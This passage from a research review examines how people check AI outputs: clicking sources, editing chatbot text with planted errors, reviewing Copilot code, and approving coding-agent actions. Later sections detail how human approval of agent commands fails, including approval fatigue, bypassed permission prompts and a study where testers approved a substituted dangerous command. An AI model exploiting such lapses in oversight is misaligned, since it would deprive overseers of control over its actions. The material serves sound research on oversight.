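| With explanation | 78.2% / 82.8% | | 1.08 / 1.05 |
| With links | 73.4% / 68.2% | 28.2% / 27.9% | 1.24 / 1.39 |
| With both | 79.9% / 76.9% | 25.0% / 22.1% | 1.30 / 1.44 |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, at least when there was no explanation. But people opened a source about as often for right answers as for wrong ones, so opening a source was not a sign that they had sensed an error.

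When people opened at least one source, they took 2.11 minutes on average, compared with 1.08 minutes when they had links but opened none. They were also more accurate, both when the AI was right (81.7% vs. 74.8%) and when it was wrong (37.0% vs. 24.2%). They accepted 97 of the 154 wrong answers when they opened a source and 350 of the 462 when they did not.

Failing to open sources therefore explains only a small part of these errors. Even if opening a source caused the whole difference in accuracy and participants had opened one every time, they would have accepted about 388 wrong answers instead of 447, a reduction of 13%.

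It is not clear why so many people opened a source and still accepted the wrong answer. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. However, to find sources for the wrong answers, Kim and colleagues asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, why the wrong answer was correct. They chose three of the results at random, so the page someone opened may not have contained the fact that settled the question.

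Links may help even when nobody opens them. People who had links but left them closed were right on 24.2% of the questions that the AI got wrong, compared with 19.5% when there were no links. The first figure excludes the times people opened a link, so the difference probably isn't just due to more careful people. The web addresses may have given people a clue, or the links may have reminded them that the answer could be wrong.

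Some errors were visible without any source. The wrong explanation for the question about Brazil gave the answer as yes, then listed populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts Brazil at about half. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves like this. People accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time with these explanations and 83.3% of the time with consistent ones. Most people still missed or discounted the contradictions, as some AutoCAMS students did with readings they had opened.

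In an earlier study by the same researchers, sixteen people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and they checked sources much more often than participants in the online experiment. In one puzzle, they had to work out how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size. One participant accepted its answer at first, then checked the sources and corrected it. In total, participants who checked sources corrected seven wrong answers and still accepted four. They did better than those who checked sources in the online experiment, but they could also ask ChatGPT further questions, and thinking aloud may have made them more careful.

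### Searching without the AI

The errors in these experiments count as missed aid errors only if people could have found the right answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* by giving some participants no AI. They asked 404 people eight difficult medical questions and let them use any source they liked. The AI was again wrong half the time.

Participants without the AI reported searching the internet for an estimated 92.9% of questions, compared with 19.1% for those who saw its ordinary answers. On the questions the AI got wrong, participants without it were right 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for those who had it. The participants without the AI were also faster, taking 1.57 minutes per question, compared with 2.13 for those who had it.

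Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, we can attribute the loss of accuracy on these questions to the AI. We can't tell how much of the loss came from people searching less. Some people may have searched and then interpreted what they found in light of the AI's wrong answer.

In two other groups, half the AI's answers began with an expression of doubt, worded in the first person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but") and impersonally for the other (such as "It's not clear, but"). Accuracy was significantly higher in the first-person group than in the group that saw no doubt (72.8% against 63.9%). The impersonal wording had a smaller effect that was not significant.

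People in the first-person group said they searched more when an answer expressed doubt, for an estimated 34.1% of those answers compared with 23.0% of the others. But they did not open more of the links. The estimated click rate was 9.9% with doubt and 14.3% without, which is not a reliable difference. The expression of doubt may have led people to search in another window, which the experiment did not log, or it may only have made them less willing to accept the answer.

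### What people report and what the log records

In the same experiment, participants reported checking sources more often than the logs recorded. Across the three groups with AI answers, they opened at least one link for 30.6% to 34.9% of answers, but said they had based their decision partly on their own reading of the linked sources for 64.2% to 71.6%.

Some of this gap probably comes from people overstating how much they checked. But the question's wording also allowed people who had read only the list of links to say they had checked. One participant assumed the AI was right if a link's title gave the same answer.

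A title can also expose an error. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, the AI wrongly stated that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved spironolactone for acne. One link below the answer was titled "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne". Off-label means for a purpose the regulator has not approved, so someone who knew the term could have spotted the error without opening the link.

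Logs can also miss searches. Without an uncertainty display, participants in that experiment reported using their own internet search for about half the questions, but the built-in panel recorded searches for only 34.2% of them. Some participants may have searched in another window or on a phone.

Statistical adjustment can greatly change a reported click rate. In their main results, Kim and colleagues (2024) estimated link-click rates of only 2.7% to 7.2%, although people opened links for about a third of the answers. The estimates are for a typical participant facing a typical question. If most people never click and a few nearly always do, the typical person's chance of clicking is close to zero even when the average is 33%.

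People differ widely in how often they open sources. In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 participants each received four replies with links. Of these participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one for every reply. Those 45 people accounted for 180 of the 318 times a participant opened any source for a reply.

Surveys usually report the share of people who check answers, which we can't compare directly with the share of answers that people check. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite an index by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verify AI-generated content. If a third of users checked one answer in ten and the rest checked none, users would check about 3% of answers overall. A single survey response also doesn't show how much people vary their checking. In Ryser and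 colleagues' online survey, one person reported trusting the information completely "if it's ok to be wrong" but only 70–80% when it had to be correct.

People may also not know how often they should have checked. Of the 187 language-model users in that survey, most of whom lived in Germany or Switzerland, 68% said they had encountered plausible but false output, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure.

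### Laboratory clicks and ordinary searches

People open sources far less often in ordinary use than in experiments. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses browsing records from 900 US adults who agreed to share them. In March 2025, their Google searches produced 12,593 pages with an AI summary. Users clicked on a source in the summary on 1% of visits to these pages.

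| Setting | How often people opened or checked sources |
|---|---|
| Thinking aloud with ChatGPT | 63.8% of cases with sources |
| Medical questions, no uncertainty shown (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 55.7%, possibly clicks per question |
| Medical questions (Kim and colleagues, 2024) | 30.6–34.9% of answers |
| General facts (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | 25.8% of answers with links |
| Google searches with an AI summary | 1% of visits |

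The 1% may be slightly too low. Pew Research Center matched clicks only to the first three links in each summary. It also reran the searches in April to see what the summaries contained, and some could have changed by then. But these problems are unlikely to explain most of a difference this large.

The tasks also differed. Participants in the experiments had to answer hard questions, often with only the AI's answer and a few links on the screen. Google users might want a shop's opening hours or a website they already know. They can also ignore the summary, and the browsing records can't show whether they read it. Users can also check the summary against the ordinary search results below it, and they clicked on one of those in 8% of visits.

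On pages without a summary, users clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. The summaries may have caused some of the difference in clicks between pages with and without them, but they also appeared for different kinds of searches. Only 8% of one- or two-word searches produced a summary, compared with 53% of searches with ten or more words. People who ask a full question may need only a short answer, and so have less reason to visit another site.

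Judging by the field figure, experiments probably overstate how often people open sources. Pew Research Center did not assess whether the summaries were right or what people did with them, so the figure doesn't show how often the unchecked summaries misled anyone.

### Is little checking a warning sign?

Ibrahim and colleagues proposed the combination of little checking and heavy reliance as a warning sign. It is a sensible reason to look more closely, but the experiments suggest that it is a poor way to identify individual errors.

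In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people accepted 688 answers without opening any of the available sources, and about 51% of those answers were wrong. When people opened a source and then agreed with the AI, 42% of the accepted answers were wrong. The AI was wrong half the time overall, so accepting an answer without opening a source was almost useless as a warning sign that the answer was wrong. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, about 95% of these warnings would be about correct answers.

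The warning sign would also have been misleading about the group that saw the diagram. Compared with the baseline group, they opened fewer links, searched less and more often reported basing their decision on the AI (74.3% of the time, against 67.5% for the baseline group), but they did not accept more wrong answers. The sign might work better when applied to a person's habits over many answers, but neither experiment tested this.

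It can also be reasonable to check little. Ibrahim and colleagues describe earlier work in which reliance depends on how likely people think the model and they themselves are to be right, and on what is at stake. An error about the year a film came out may do no harm. Under the earlier rule, which compares the time spent checking with the time lost to errors, if an AI is wrong 5% of the time and opening a source catches 13% of its errors, a one-minute check is worthwhile only when an error would make the person lose more than about two and a half hours.

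People can use what they already know, instead of a source, to check a model's output. One person in the survey by Ryser and colleagues used a language model only to shorten or rearrange their own text, and discarded anything they did not like. A log would show heavy use and no source openings, although this person could often judge the output from memory.

How much a click helps someone check an answer also depends on the source. Some participants in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues found broken or irrelevant links. A few took these as a sign that the AI had made a mistake, which might be useful, but a broken link doesn't directly show whether the answer is right. Someone who has found several bad links may sensibly stop clicking and search elsewhere, which a log that counts only link clicks would record as less checking.

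A source can open and still not support the answer. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of popular AI search engines that found frequent inaccurate citations and unsupported statements. A reader who sees a relevant page and assumes it supports the answer may become more confident in an error, even though the log records a check.

The warning is much more convincing when an error would be serious and a check is easy and decisive. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who unknowingly submitted a court brief citing six non-existent cases that a language model had generated. A search of a legal database would probably have shown that the cases did not exist. To identify such situations from a log, researchers would need to record what was at stake and whether the available sources could settle the question.

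## Action logs from writing and planning with an erring language model

People who write a summary or plan a trip with a language model spend many minutes reading, copying, editing and asking further questions, and source clicks capture only a small part of this. Liu and colleagues therefore logged the mouse and keyboard actions of 77 participants as they worked with a chatbot that gave false information. They found five patterns of behavior associated with accepting or avoiding the errors, but did not show that these patterns could be used to predict a user's mistake before it happens.

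### Three tasks with planted errors

Participants worked online, with the task on the left half of the screen and a GPT-4 chatbot on the right. They had 15 minutes for each trial. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give specific false information and to defend it if anyone objected.

| Task | Planted errors | What could expose them | Overreliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking with plausible reasons | The participant's own knowledge | How much worse the ranking was with the chatbot than without it |
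| Summarise a 700-word article about sneezing | 11 altered facts | The article | Share of the 11 errors in the summary |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices | Web searches | Share of the 20 errors in the plan |

In the survival quiz, each participant ranked one set of items with the chatbot and the other without it. Liu and colleagues scored each ranking by the average number of places its items were from their positions in an expert ranking. They then took the difference between each participant's two scores and rescaled it so that the lowest difference among the participants became 0 and the highest became 1.

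A participant whose items are on average 3 places out without the chatbot and 5 places out with it has a difference of 2. If all participants' differences range from −1 to 4, this person scores (2 + 1)/5, or 0.6. Someone who ranked the items equally well with and without the chatbot would score 0.2, so a score above zero doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbot misled the participant. The quiz also allowed no outside information, so a participant who knew little about the moon may have had no way to discover the error. Following the chatbot would then not be a missed aid error in the usual sense.

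The other two scores depend partly on how much of the chatbot's text people used. Someone who pastes in a long list of sights can copy more of the 20 errors than someone who writes a short plan, even if both check equally carefully. The scoring method itself therefore creates some link between copying and overreliance.

### From actions to clusters

A browser extension recorded mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, typing, deleting, highlighting, copying, pasting and pauses, and whether each happened on the task page or the chatbot page. After removing incomplete logs, Liu and colleagues had 62 for the quiz, 70 for the summary and 60 for the trip. They then analysed the logs in five steps:

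1. They cut each session into windows of a fixed length, from 10 to 60 seconds, with a new window starting every second.
2. They trained a neural network called an autoencoder to compress the actions in each window into 64 numbers and then reconstruct the actions from those numbers. Windows with similar actions should get similar numbers. Each combination of task and window length had its own network, 18 in all.
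3. A clustering algorithm grouped similar windows. The researchers kept groups that appeared under at least three settings of the algorithm, which left 154 clusters.
4. They assigned a separate set of test windows to these clusters. They kept a cluster only if the average overreliance scores of its training and test windows were within 0.15 of each other and did not differ significantly. This left 54 clusters.
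5. They compared the scores in each cluster with those of the other windows. Overreliance was significantly high or low in 18 clusters, and neither in the other 36.

The researchers then read the 20 windows closest to the centre of each selected cluster and described what people seemed to be doing. Such descriptions involve judgement. In *RelianceScope* (2026), three researchers used chat messages and code edits to classify how students used a chatbot's replies. They agreed 71.6% of the time in their fourth round of classification.

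### Returning to the answer is not checking it

These are the five patterns that Liu and colleagues found:

| Behaviour | Task | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | 5 to 6 times in 60 seconds, often whole paragraphs | 1 to 3 times, sometimes followed by editing |
| Reading the task page early on | Summary and trip | Not found | Scrolling and pausing, first seen about 16 or 17 seconds into the task |
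| Consulting the chatbot's answer | Quiz | A return to the answer for each item, with 3 to 4 page switches in 10 seconds | One scroll through the answer, then a series of rankings without it |
| Moving around the page | Summary | Rapid scrolling, then one long copy or paste | Clicking, typing and deleting in particular places |
| Pausing before a question | Quiz | A long pause on the task page, then typing and deleting in the chat | Not found |

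Some of these patterns come from very few people. The frequent returns to the chatbot's answer appeared in one cluster of seven participants, and the pause before a question appeared in nine.

The returns to the chatbot's answer are still the most useful finding for anyone measuring how people check. Participants who went back to the answer for every item looked at it more often than those who read it once, so a simple count of looks would have made them seem more careful. But they were looking at the aid's output, apparently to copy the ranking item by item, and a measure like AVIS would not have counted these returns.

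Of the five patterns, only early reading clearly involves raw data, and only in the summary task, where the article was on the task page. None involves searching the web, although that was the main way to expose the false travel details.

The pause before a question may signal doubt. Participants in that cluster typed questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?", and one reported that the chatbot had talked them out of their disagreement. These participants had sensed a problem but asked the same chatbot that had made the error, which had been instructed to defend its answer.

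### Do the patterns predict errors?

Liu and colleagues labelled every window with the participant's score for the whole task, so a careful minute in an otherwise careless session counts as careless. A full 15-minute session contains 841 windows of 60 seconds, each sharing 59 seconds with the next. Seventy such sessions would produce almost 59,000 windows but scores from only 70 people, so a statistical test that treated the windows as independent would greatly exaggerate the strength of the evidence.

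The researchers report leaving out one participant at a time to validate the autoencoders, but they don't report whether they also kept each person's windows together when they divided the data for the clusters into training and test sets. If they divided it by window, nearly identical windows from one person could be in both sets, as may have happened with Li's gaze data. Here, those windows would also have exactly the same score. Agreement between training and test scores would then mainly show that the method can match people with themselves, and we would learn little about how well it works for new users.

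Splitting the data by person would make the test more meaningful, but the test would still be weak. A cluster with no relation to overreliance could easily pass, because its average would be close to the overall average in both sets of data. A small cluster could pass because it has too few people to show a significant difference. Since the researchers used the test data to choose the 54 clusters, they would need a third group of people to measure how well the chosen clusters predict overreliance.

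Heavy pasting is often part of the mistake rather than an earlier sign of it, because pasting a paragraph that contains a false price puts the error into the plan. Reading the task page in the first 20 seconds may predict errors better, because it usually happens before the participant has accepted much from the chatbot. It is also the only pattern that appeared in more than one task. But Liu and colleagues did not test how well early reading alone predicts later errors, and they acknowledge that they have too little data to build a predictive model.

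### What a paste count misses

People can also absorb a chatbot's suggestions without pasting them, and counting pastes would not detect this. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) compared the wording and tone of 47 people's writing with those of an AI's suggestions. People who had seen a complete AI answer wrote text more similar to it. The suggestions were accurate, so the similarity is evidence of influence but not of missed errors.

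Someone who pastes text may still have read it. In *TraceMind*, Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026) had 62 people write an announcement or an advertisement for a roommate with a chatbot, then asked them multiple-choice questions about facts in their own final drafts. They correctly answered questions about 73.7% of the facts taken word for word from the chatbot and 74.5% of those worded differently in the draft.

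Their later actions mattered more. They recognised 67.7% of the facts they never edited, 76.3% of those they edited once and 79.4% of those they revised repeatedly. They also recognised more of the facts they had gone back to, whereas in the survival quiz, frequent returns to the chatbot's answer were associated with high overreliance. These results are compatible because the quiz measured overreliance, while Mei and colleagues measured whether people had taken in the information. A writer can remember the museum ticket price in a draft without knowing that it is wrong, so taking in the information is necessary for catching most errors but not enough.

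### Warning people while they work

Liu and colleagues suggest that software could use the patterns they found to trigger help during a task. If someone pastes repeatedly, it could highlight the names and numbers that need checking. If someone keeps switching to the chatbot, it could ask them to list all their questions first. If someone navigates too quickly, it could limit how far they can scroll. But Liu and colleagues also warn that the same behaviour can have different causes. Their 15-minute limit, for example, may have made people copy more.

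The study by Mei and colleagues gives a better idea of how accurate such warnings might be. Their model followed each fact through the chat and the draft and used the writer's actions to predict whether the writer would recognise it. They tested it only on people who were not in the training data. It achieved an area under the curve of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. A simpler model that used totals such as time on screen, clicks, pastes and edits reached 0.62, slightly worse than the 0.65 from a model that used only the fact's wording and context.

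Even with the better model, roughly half the warnings would have been about things the writer already knew. Its reported scores imply that it flagged about 280 of the 306 facts that writers failed to recognise, but also about 270 of the 881 that they recognised. The model used the log of the whole session, so the results apply to warnings given just before someone submits a draft, not to warnings given earlier in the session.

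These studies include no comparable test for warnings about false information. To run one, researchers would have to record when each error reached the user and when the user accepted it, then predict the outcome for new people using only the actions in between.

### Clarifying questions and faulty plans

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, recorded simpler measures separately for each answer. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a dinner. A brief listed the requirements, and an AI assistant proposed a plan in three paragraphs. Of the 540 plans, 360 broke one of the requirements.

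Half the participants first answered two questions from the assistant about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to fit the lock themselves. A faulty plan would respect that preference but include a part that took two weeks to arrive, although the brief required installation within one week.

| | No questions | Questions first | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the plan | 80.7 s | 55.0 s | Yes |
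| Plans for which people opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |

The group that spent less time reviewing accepted more faulty plans. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so we can attribute both differences to the questions and the personalised plans that followed them. But we can't conclude that the shorter review caused the extra acceptances. People in that group also accepted more of the correct plans, perhaps because those plans suited their preferences better.

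In the group that answered questions, people accepted 60% of faulty plans when the error was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was in another part. Review time and source use did not differ significantly between the two cases, so neither measure accounts for the gap. People in this group also did not take reliably longer over faulty plans than over correct ones, unlike the AutoCAMS students who slowed down when they rejected a wrong diagnosis.

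Zheng and colleagues did not test whether people were less likely to accept a faulty plan when they reviewed it for longer or opened its sources. The study therefore leaves open whether people made fewer errors on the plans they reviewed more, and it gives no good evidence that opening sources went with fewer errors.

Opening sources may not have helped because the sources agreed with the plans, including the faulty ones. People could find the error only by comparing the plan with the brief. The brief stayed on the screen beside the chat, so the log did not record when people reread it. In a pilot study, the researchers also tried factual errors that contradicted the sources, but only one of 21 people identified them, compared with six for the broken requirements. They dropped the factual errors from the main experiment, which removed the cases in which opening a source would have been most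 useful.

The review times are also hard to interpret because participants had to wait at least 20 seconds after the full plan appeared before they could evaluate it. We therefore can't tell from the log whether someone was ready to accept after three seconds or read for the full 20. If we subtract the compulsory wait from both averages, the group that answered questions spent 42% less time reviewing, rather than 32% less. The wait may also have made people read more than they would in ordinary use.

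At the end, Zheng and colleagues explained each error and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Participants had left the faulty paragraph unchanged in about 39 (24%) of the cases where they said they had noticed the error, 76 (90%) of those where they had only suspected a problem, and 105 (92%) of those where they had noticed nothing. By these reports, slightly more than half of the accepted errors had aroused at least some suspicion, though people may overstate what they noticed once they know the answer. A general warning to be careful might add little for people who are already suspicious, but pointing them to the requirement in question could help them settle the doubt.

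## Programmers reviewing AI-written code and approving agents' actions

Programmers can check an AI's work by running it, which most writers and planners can't do. But a test exposes an error only if it runs the faulty code, so programmers also have to read the code. Researchers have recorded programmers doing both, first with tools that complete a line or a function, and more recently with agents that work alone for minutes or hours.

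### Accepting first and checking later

The 2022 version of GitHub Copilot showed a suggestion in grey text whenever the programmer paused. The programmer could accept it with one key or reject it by typing something else. Copilot logged when each suggestion appeared and how the programmer responded, so the obvious measure of checking was the time between the suggestion and the response.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, tested how much this measure leaves out. They gave 21 programmers a task of up to 20 minutes, then immediately had them watch a recording of their own screen. Software had split the recording into segments wherever a suggestion appeared or the programmer responded to one. The programmers labelled each segment with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code, waiting for a suggestion or verifying one. Because each segment could have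 only one label, the resulting shares of time are approximate.

Thinking about or verifying suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity. Writing new code took 14.1%.

In 61 pieces, programmers said they had accepted a suggestion without fully checking it and planned to check it later. Mozannar and colleagues give two reasons. Accepted code appears in colour, which makes it easier to read, and Copilot sometimes offered one line at a time, so the first line made little sense until the rest had arrived.

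| | Checked before accepting | Put off checking |
|---|---|---|
| Average checking time, up to acceptance | 3.96 s | 3.25 s |
| Average checking time, including afterwards | 7.03 s | 15.21 s |
| Checked immediately after accepting | 19% | 53% |
| Edited the accepted code | 18% | 53% |

A log that ended when the programmer accepted a suggestion would have recorded only about a fifth of the checking time for the suggestions in the right-hand column. It would also have made the two kinds of acceptance look almost the same. Acceptance rates can also mislead, because a programmer may accept a suggestion only to get a better look at it.

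Mozannar and colleagues recommend also counting how many accepted suggestions are still in the code after, say, ten minutes. This is a better measure of whether programmers kept the suggestions, but it also counts suggestions with bugs that nobody noticed. The researchers did not test whether programmers who put off checking missed more bugs.

### Looking longer at code labelled as AI-written

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted bugs in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*. They asked 28 people, mostly students, to check and repair three Java programs containing 12 bugs that Copilot had produced. They tracked participants' eyes and logged their activity in the code editor. Half the participants were told that Copilot had written the code. Of the 14 who were not told, 11 did not realise it.

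| Average | Knew that Copilot wrote the code | Did not know | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 57.7% | 44.6% | Yes |
| Total fixation time per task | 254 s | 207 s | Borderline |
| Time reading the task instructions | 49 s | 67 s | Yes |
| Uses of search and navigation tools | 4.6 | 2.8 | No |
| Uses of Copilot | 11.2 | 6.1 | No |
| Copying, cutting and pasting | 7.8 | 11.3 | Yes |

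Participants who knew where the code came from looked at it for longer and fixed about 1.6 more of the 12 bugs. Because participants were randomly assigned, we can conclude that the information led to the extra repairs, but not that the longer looking did. The informed group also seemed to use Copilot more, which may have helped them fix bugs. The researchers correlated success with one gaze measure, how participants split their time between the code and its comments, which contained the prompts given to Copilot. The correlation was only 0.10 and not statistically significant.

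Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, varied only whether code was labelled as AI-generated. Thirty-two software practitioners reviewed four files that people had written before Copilot existed. In two of the files, a label attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Other participants saw the same passages without the label.

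Reviewers spent longer on labelled code, especially when it was complex. For one 25-line passage, the label increased fixation time by about 15 seconds, or 60%. The length of their eye jumps between fixations did not change. Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of thorough reading, and conclude that reviewers took more time without being more thorough. That conclusion is doubtful, because someone who reads every line twice doubles their fixation time without changing the length of the jumps. The label also gave reviewers a prompt to compare the code with, and 14 of the 32 said they had used it.

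The researchers had planted faults in all four files but did not score whether reviewers found them, so it is unclear whether the extra 15 seconds helped. Neither study suggests that an AI label makes people careless. If anything, people look harder when they know an AI wrote the code, at least in a laboratory where reviewing is their only task.

### Why a 97% approval rate is hard to interpret

A coding agent edits files and runs commands over many steps, and either asks permission along the way or reports when it has finished. The user therefore has to check its actions as well as its code. A programmer who puts off reading new code can still catch a bug before release, but if a command deletes the only copy of a file, checking the command afterwards won't recover the file.

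Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", meaning people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed.

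Careful and careless users could both produce the 97% approval rate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and the user rejects 30. The user caught every dangerous request if there were ten and all ten were among the 30, but missed at least 70 if there were 100. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, always catching it rather than never catching it changes the approval rate by 0.1 percentage points. The gap between plans and commands is equally ambiguous, because people may read plans more carefully or may find more to dislike in a plan than in a routine command.

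The approval rate also leaves out everything the agent did without asking. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts bypassed. A user who exempts all the harmless commands will see a riskier set of requests than one who exempts nothing, so their approval rates aren't comparable.

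To measure missed errors, researchers need to know which requests were wrong. Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on code in a test environment. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

This is strong evidence that approval prompts can fail badly, though the exact rate may not apply to people working on their own projects. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and some may have read the command and assumed that the test environment was safe. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these prompts with its automated check. The study recorded whether testers approved the command, not whether they read it. Recording how long each request stayed on the screen would have helped, since someone who approves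 a long command in half a second can't have read it properly.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. They may have become less careful during the session. But people who click through requests without reading them probably also reach the fiftieth request sooner, so the late group may have contained more careless people from the start. In AutoCAMS, researchers set how many correct diagnoses came before the failure, and a longer run of them did not increase errors.

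### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Interruptions also rose over a similar range, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.

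Both changes are consistent with Anthropic's explanation that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Suppose a new user and an experienced user each stop the agent in nine turns out of 100. The new user rejects four requests and interrupts five times. The experienced user gets no approval requests, so all nine stops are interruptions. If rejections don't count as interruptions, the two users' interruption rates are 5% and 9%, even though they stepped in equally often.

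Other explanations are possible. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings push new users towards approving each action. People who reach 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start.

Users also sometimes interrupt for reasons other than checking. Anthropic's own model classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. An interruption does suggest that someone was paying attention at that moment. In the 91% of turns without an interruption, the user may have been watching and had no reason to step in, or no one may have been watching.

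Programmers' self-reports suggest that how carefully they review AI-written code is largely unrelated to how carefully they review agents' actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference is not reliable. Approval without close review was most common for internet access and connections to outside tools (36%) and least common for reading passwords or other sensitive files (21%).

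Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear of and how many requests they approve. All these figures are self-reported, and participants in the source-checking experiments reported more checking than the logs recorded. If developers overstate their care in the same way, the true percentages are higher.

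### Planted defects in an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) provides the most complete record of people checking an agent's code. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct. In two others it failed the supplied tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the tests. Participants knew that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code. They could read the code, run it on their own examples, reopen the requirements or question the agent.

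Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. These are the averages for the two outcomes:

| | Resolved | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the task | 10.8 min | 5.8 min |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |
| Fixations per minute | 147 | 167 |
| Self-rated thoroughness (1 to 5) | 4.14 | 3.49 |

Time separated the outcomes best, but people must have spent some of the extra five minutes repairing the defect after finding it. The pauses in typing have the same problem. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that people were reading or thinking during them, but those who had found a defect and asked the agent to fix it would also have stopped typing while they waited.

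Gaze was less useful. Across all the tasks, people made fewer fixations per minute when they resolved the defect. But the 16 participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations per minute on the one they resolved. The overall difference may therefore reflect which people tended to find defects rather than how a person's gaze changed when they found one. A supervisor could draw opposite conclusions from fixation rate depending on whether they used it to compare programmers or to follow a single programmer.

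Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had found the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it. Skill in Python mattered more, with beginners resolving 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The experienced users in Anthropic's data may therefore know their tool well without being better at catching its mistakes.

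A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came directly after a task that had failed its tests, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they resolved it in one of 11. In AutoCAMS, by contrast, students who had met an early wrong diagnosis still checked more after 20 correct ones. However, the one-in-11 result comes from only six people, and some of the programming tasks were much harder than others.

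Some participants missed defects because they ran only general checks, some because they never produced a result that would have exposed the fault, and some because they misinterpreted the evidence they had. The last group resembles the AutoCAMS students who accepted the diagnosis even after opening a reading that contradicted it.

### Records that could stand in for gaze

Few programmers work with an eye tracker, but their software can record which changes they open, what they run and how long they take. An unopened diff (the display of lines a change adds or removes) suggests that the reviewer skipped the check, although they may have read the file in another program. An opened diff is weaker evidence that they checked the change, as with the hidden readings in AutoCAMS. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who said they inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of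 risky action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to live systems.

A log of tests needs to record what each test covered. Suppose a function should leave refunded charges out of a customer's total, but the agent's version includes them. A reviewer could run it on 20 lists of charges without a refund and get 20 correct answers, while one list with a refund would reveal the error. A count of runs would rank that reviewer above one who ran only the list with a refund. A measure modelled on AVIS would instead record whether the reviewer ran any test that could expose the fault. This works in an experiment because the researcher planted the fault, but at work nobody knows in advance which test is needed.

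Time per changed line is easier to calculate. A reviewer who approves a 400-line change after two minutes has spent an average of 0.3 seconds per line and can't have read most of it closely. Choosing a minimum time is harder. Without the AI label, reviewers in the study by Khojah and colleagues fixated on a complicated six-line passage for about 2.5 seconds per line, but spent only about one second per line on the 25-line passage. A minimum of two seconds per line would have flagged their normal reading of the longer passage as too fast.

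Review time also depends on what else is on the screen. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which some reviewers saw AI-written fixes alongside the code they were reviewing. Showing the fixes increased the time reviewers spent looking at each diff by 5.5%. Engineers said they felt they also had to check the AI's fixes. The increase disappeared in a second version that hid the fixes until the reviewer chose to open them. Reviewers therefore probably spent the extra time on the fixes rather than on reading the original code more closely.

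Review comments are a poor substitute for any of these records, because someone can read and approve a change without commenting. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), a study of code that agents submitted to public projects, acknowledges this possibility but counts changes without comments as unreviewed.

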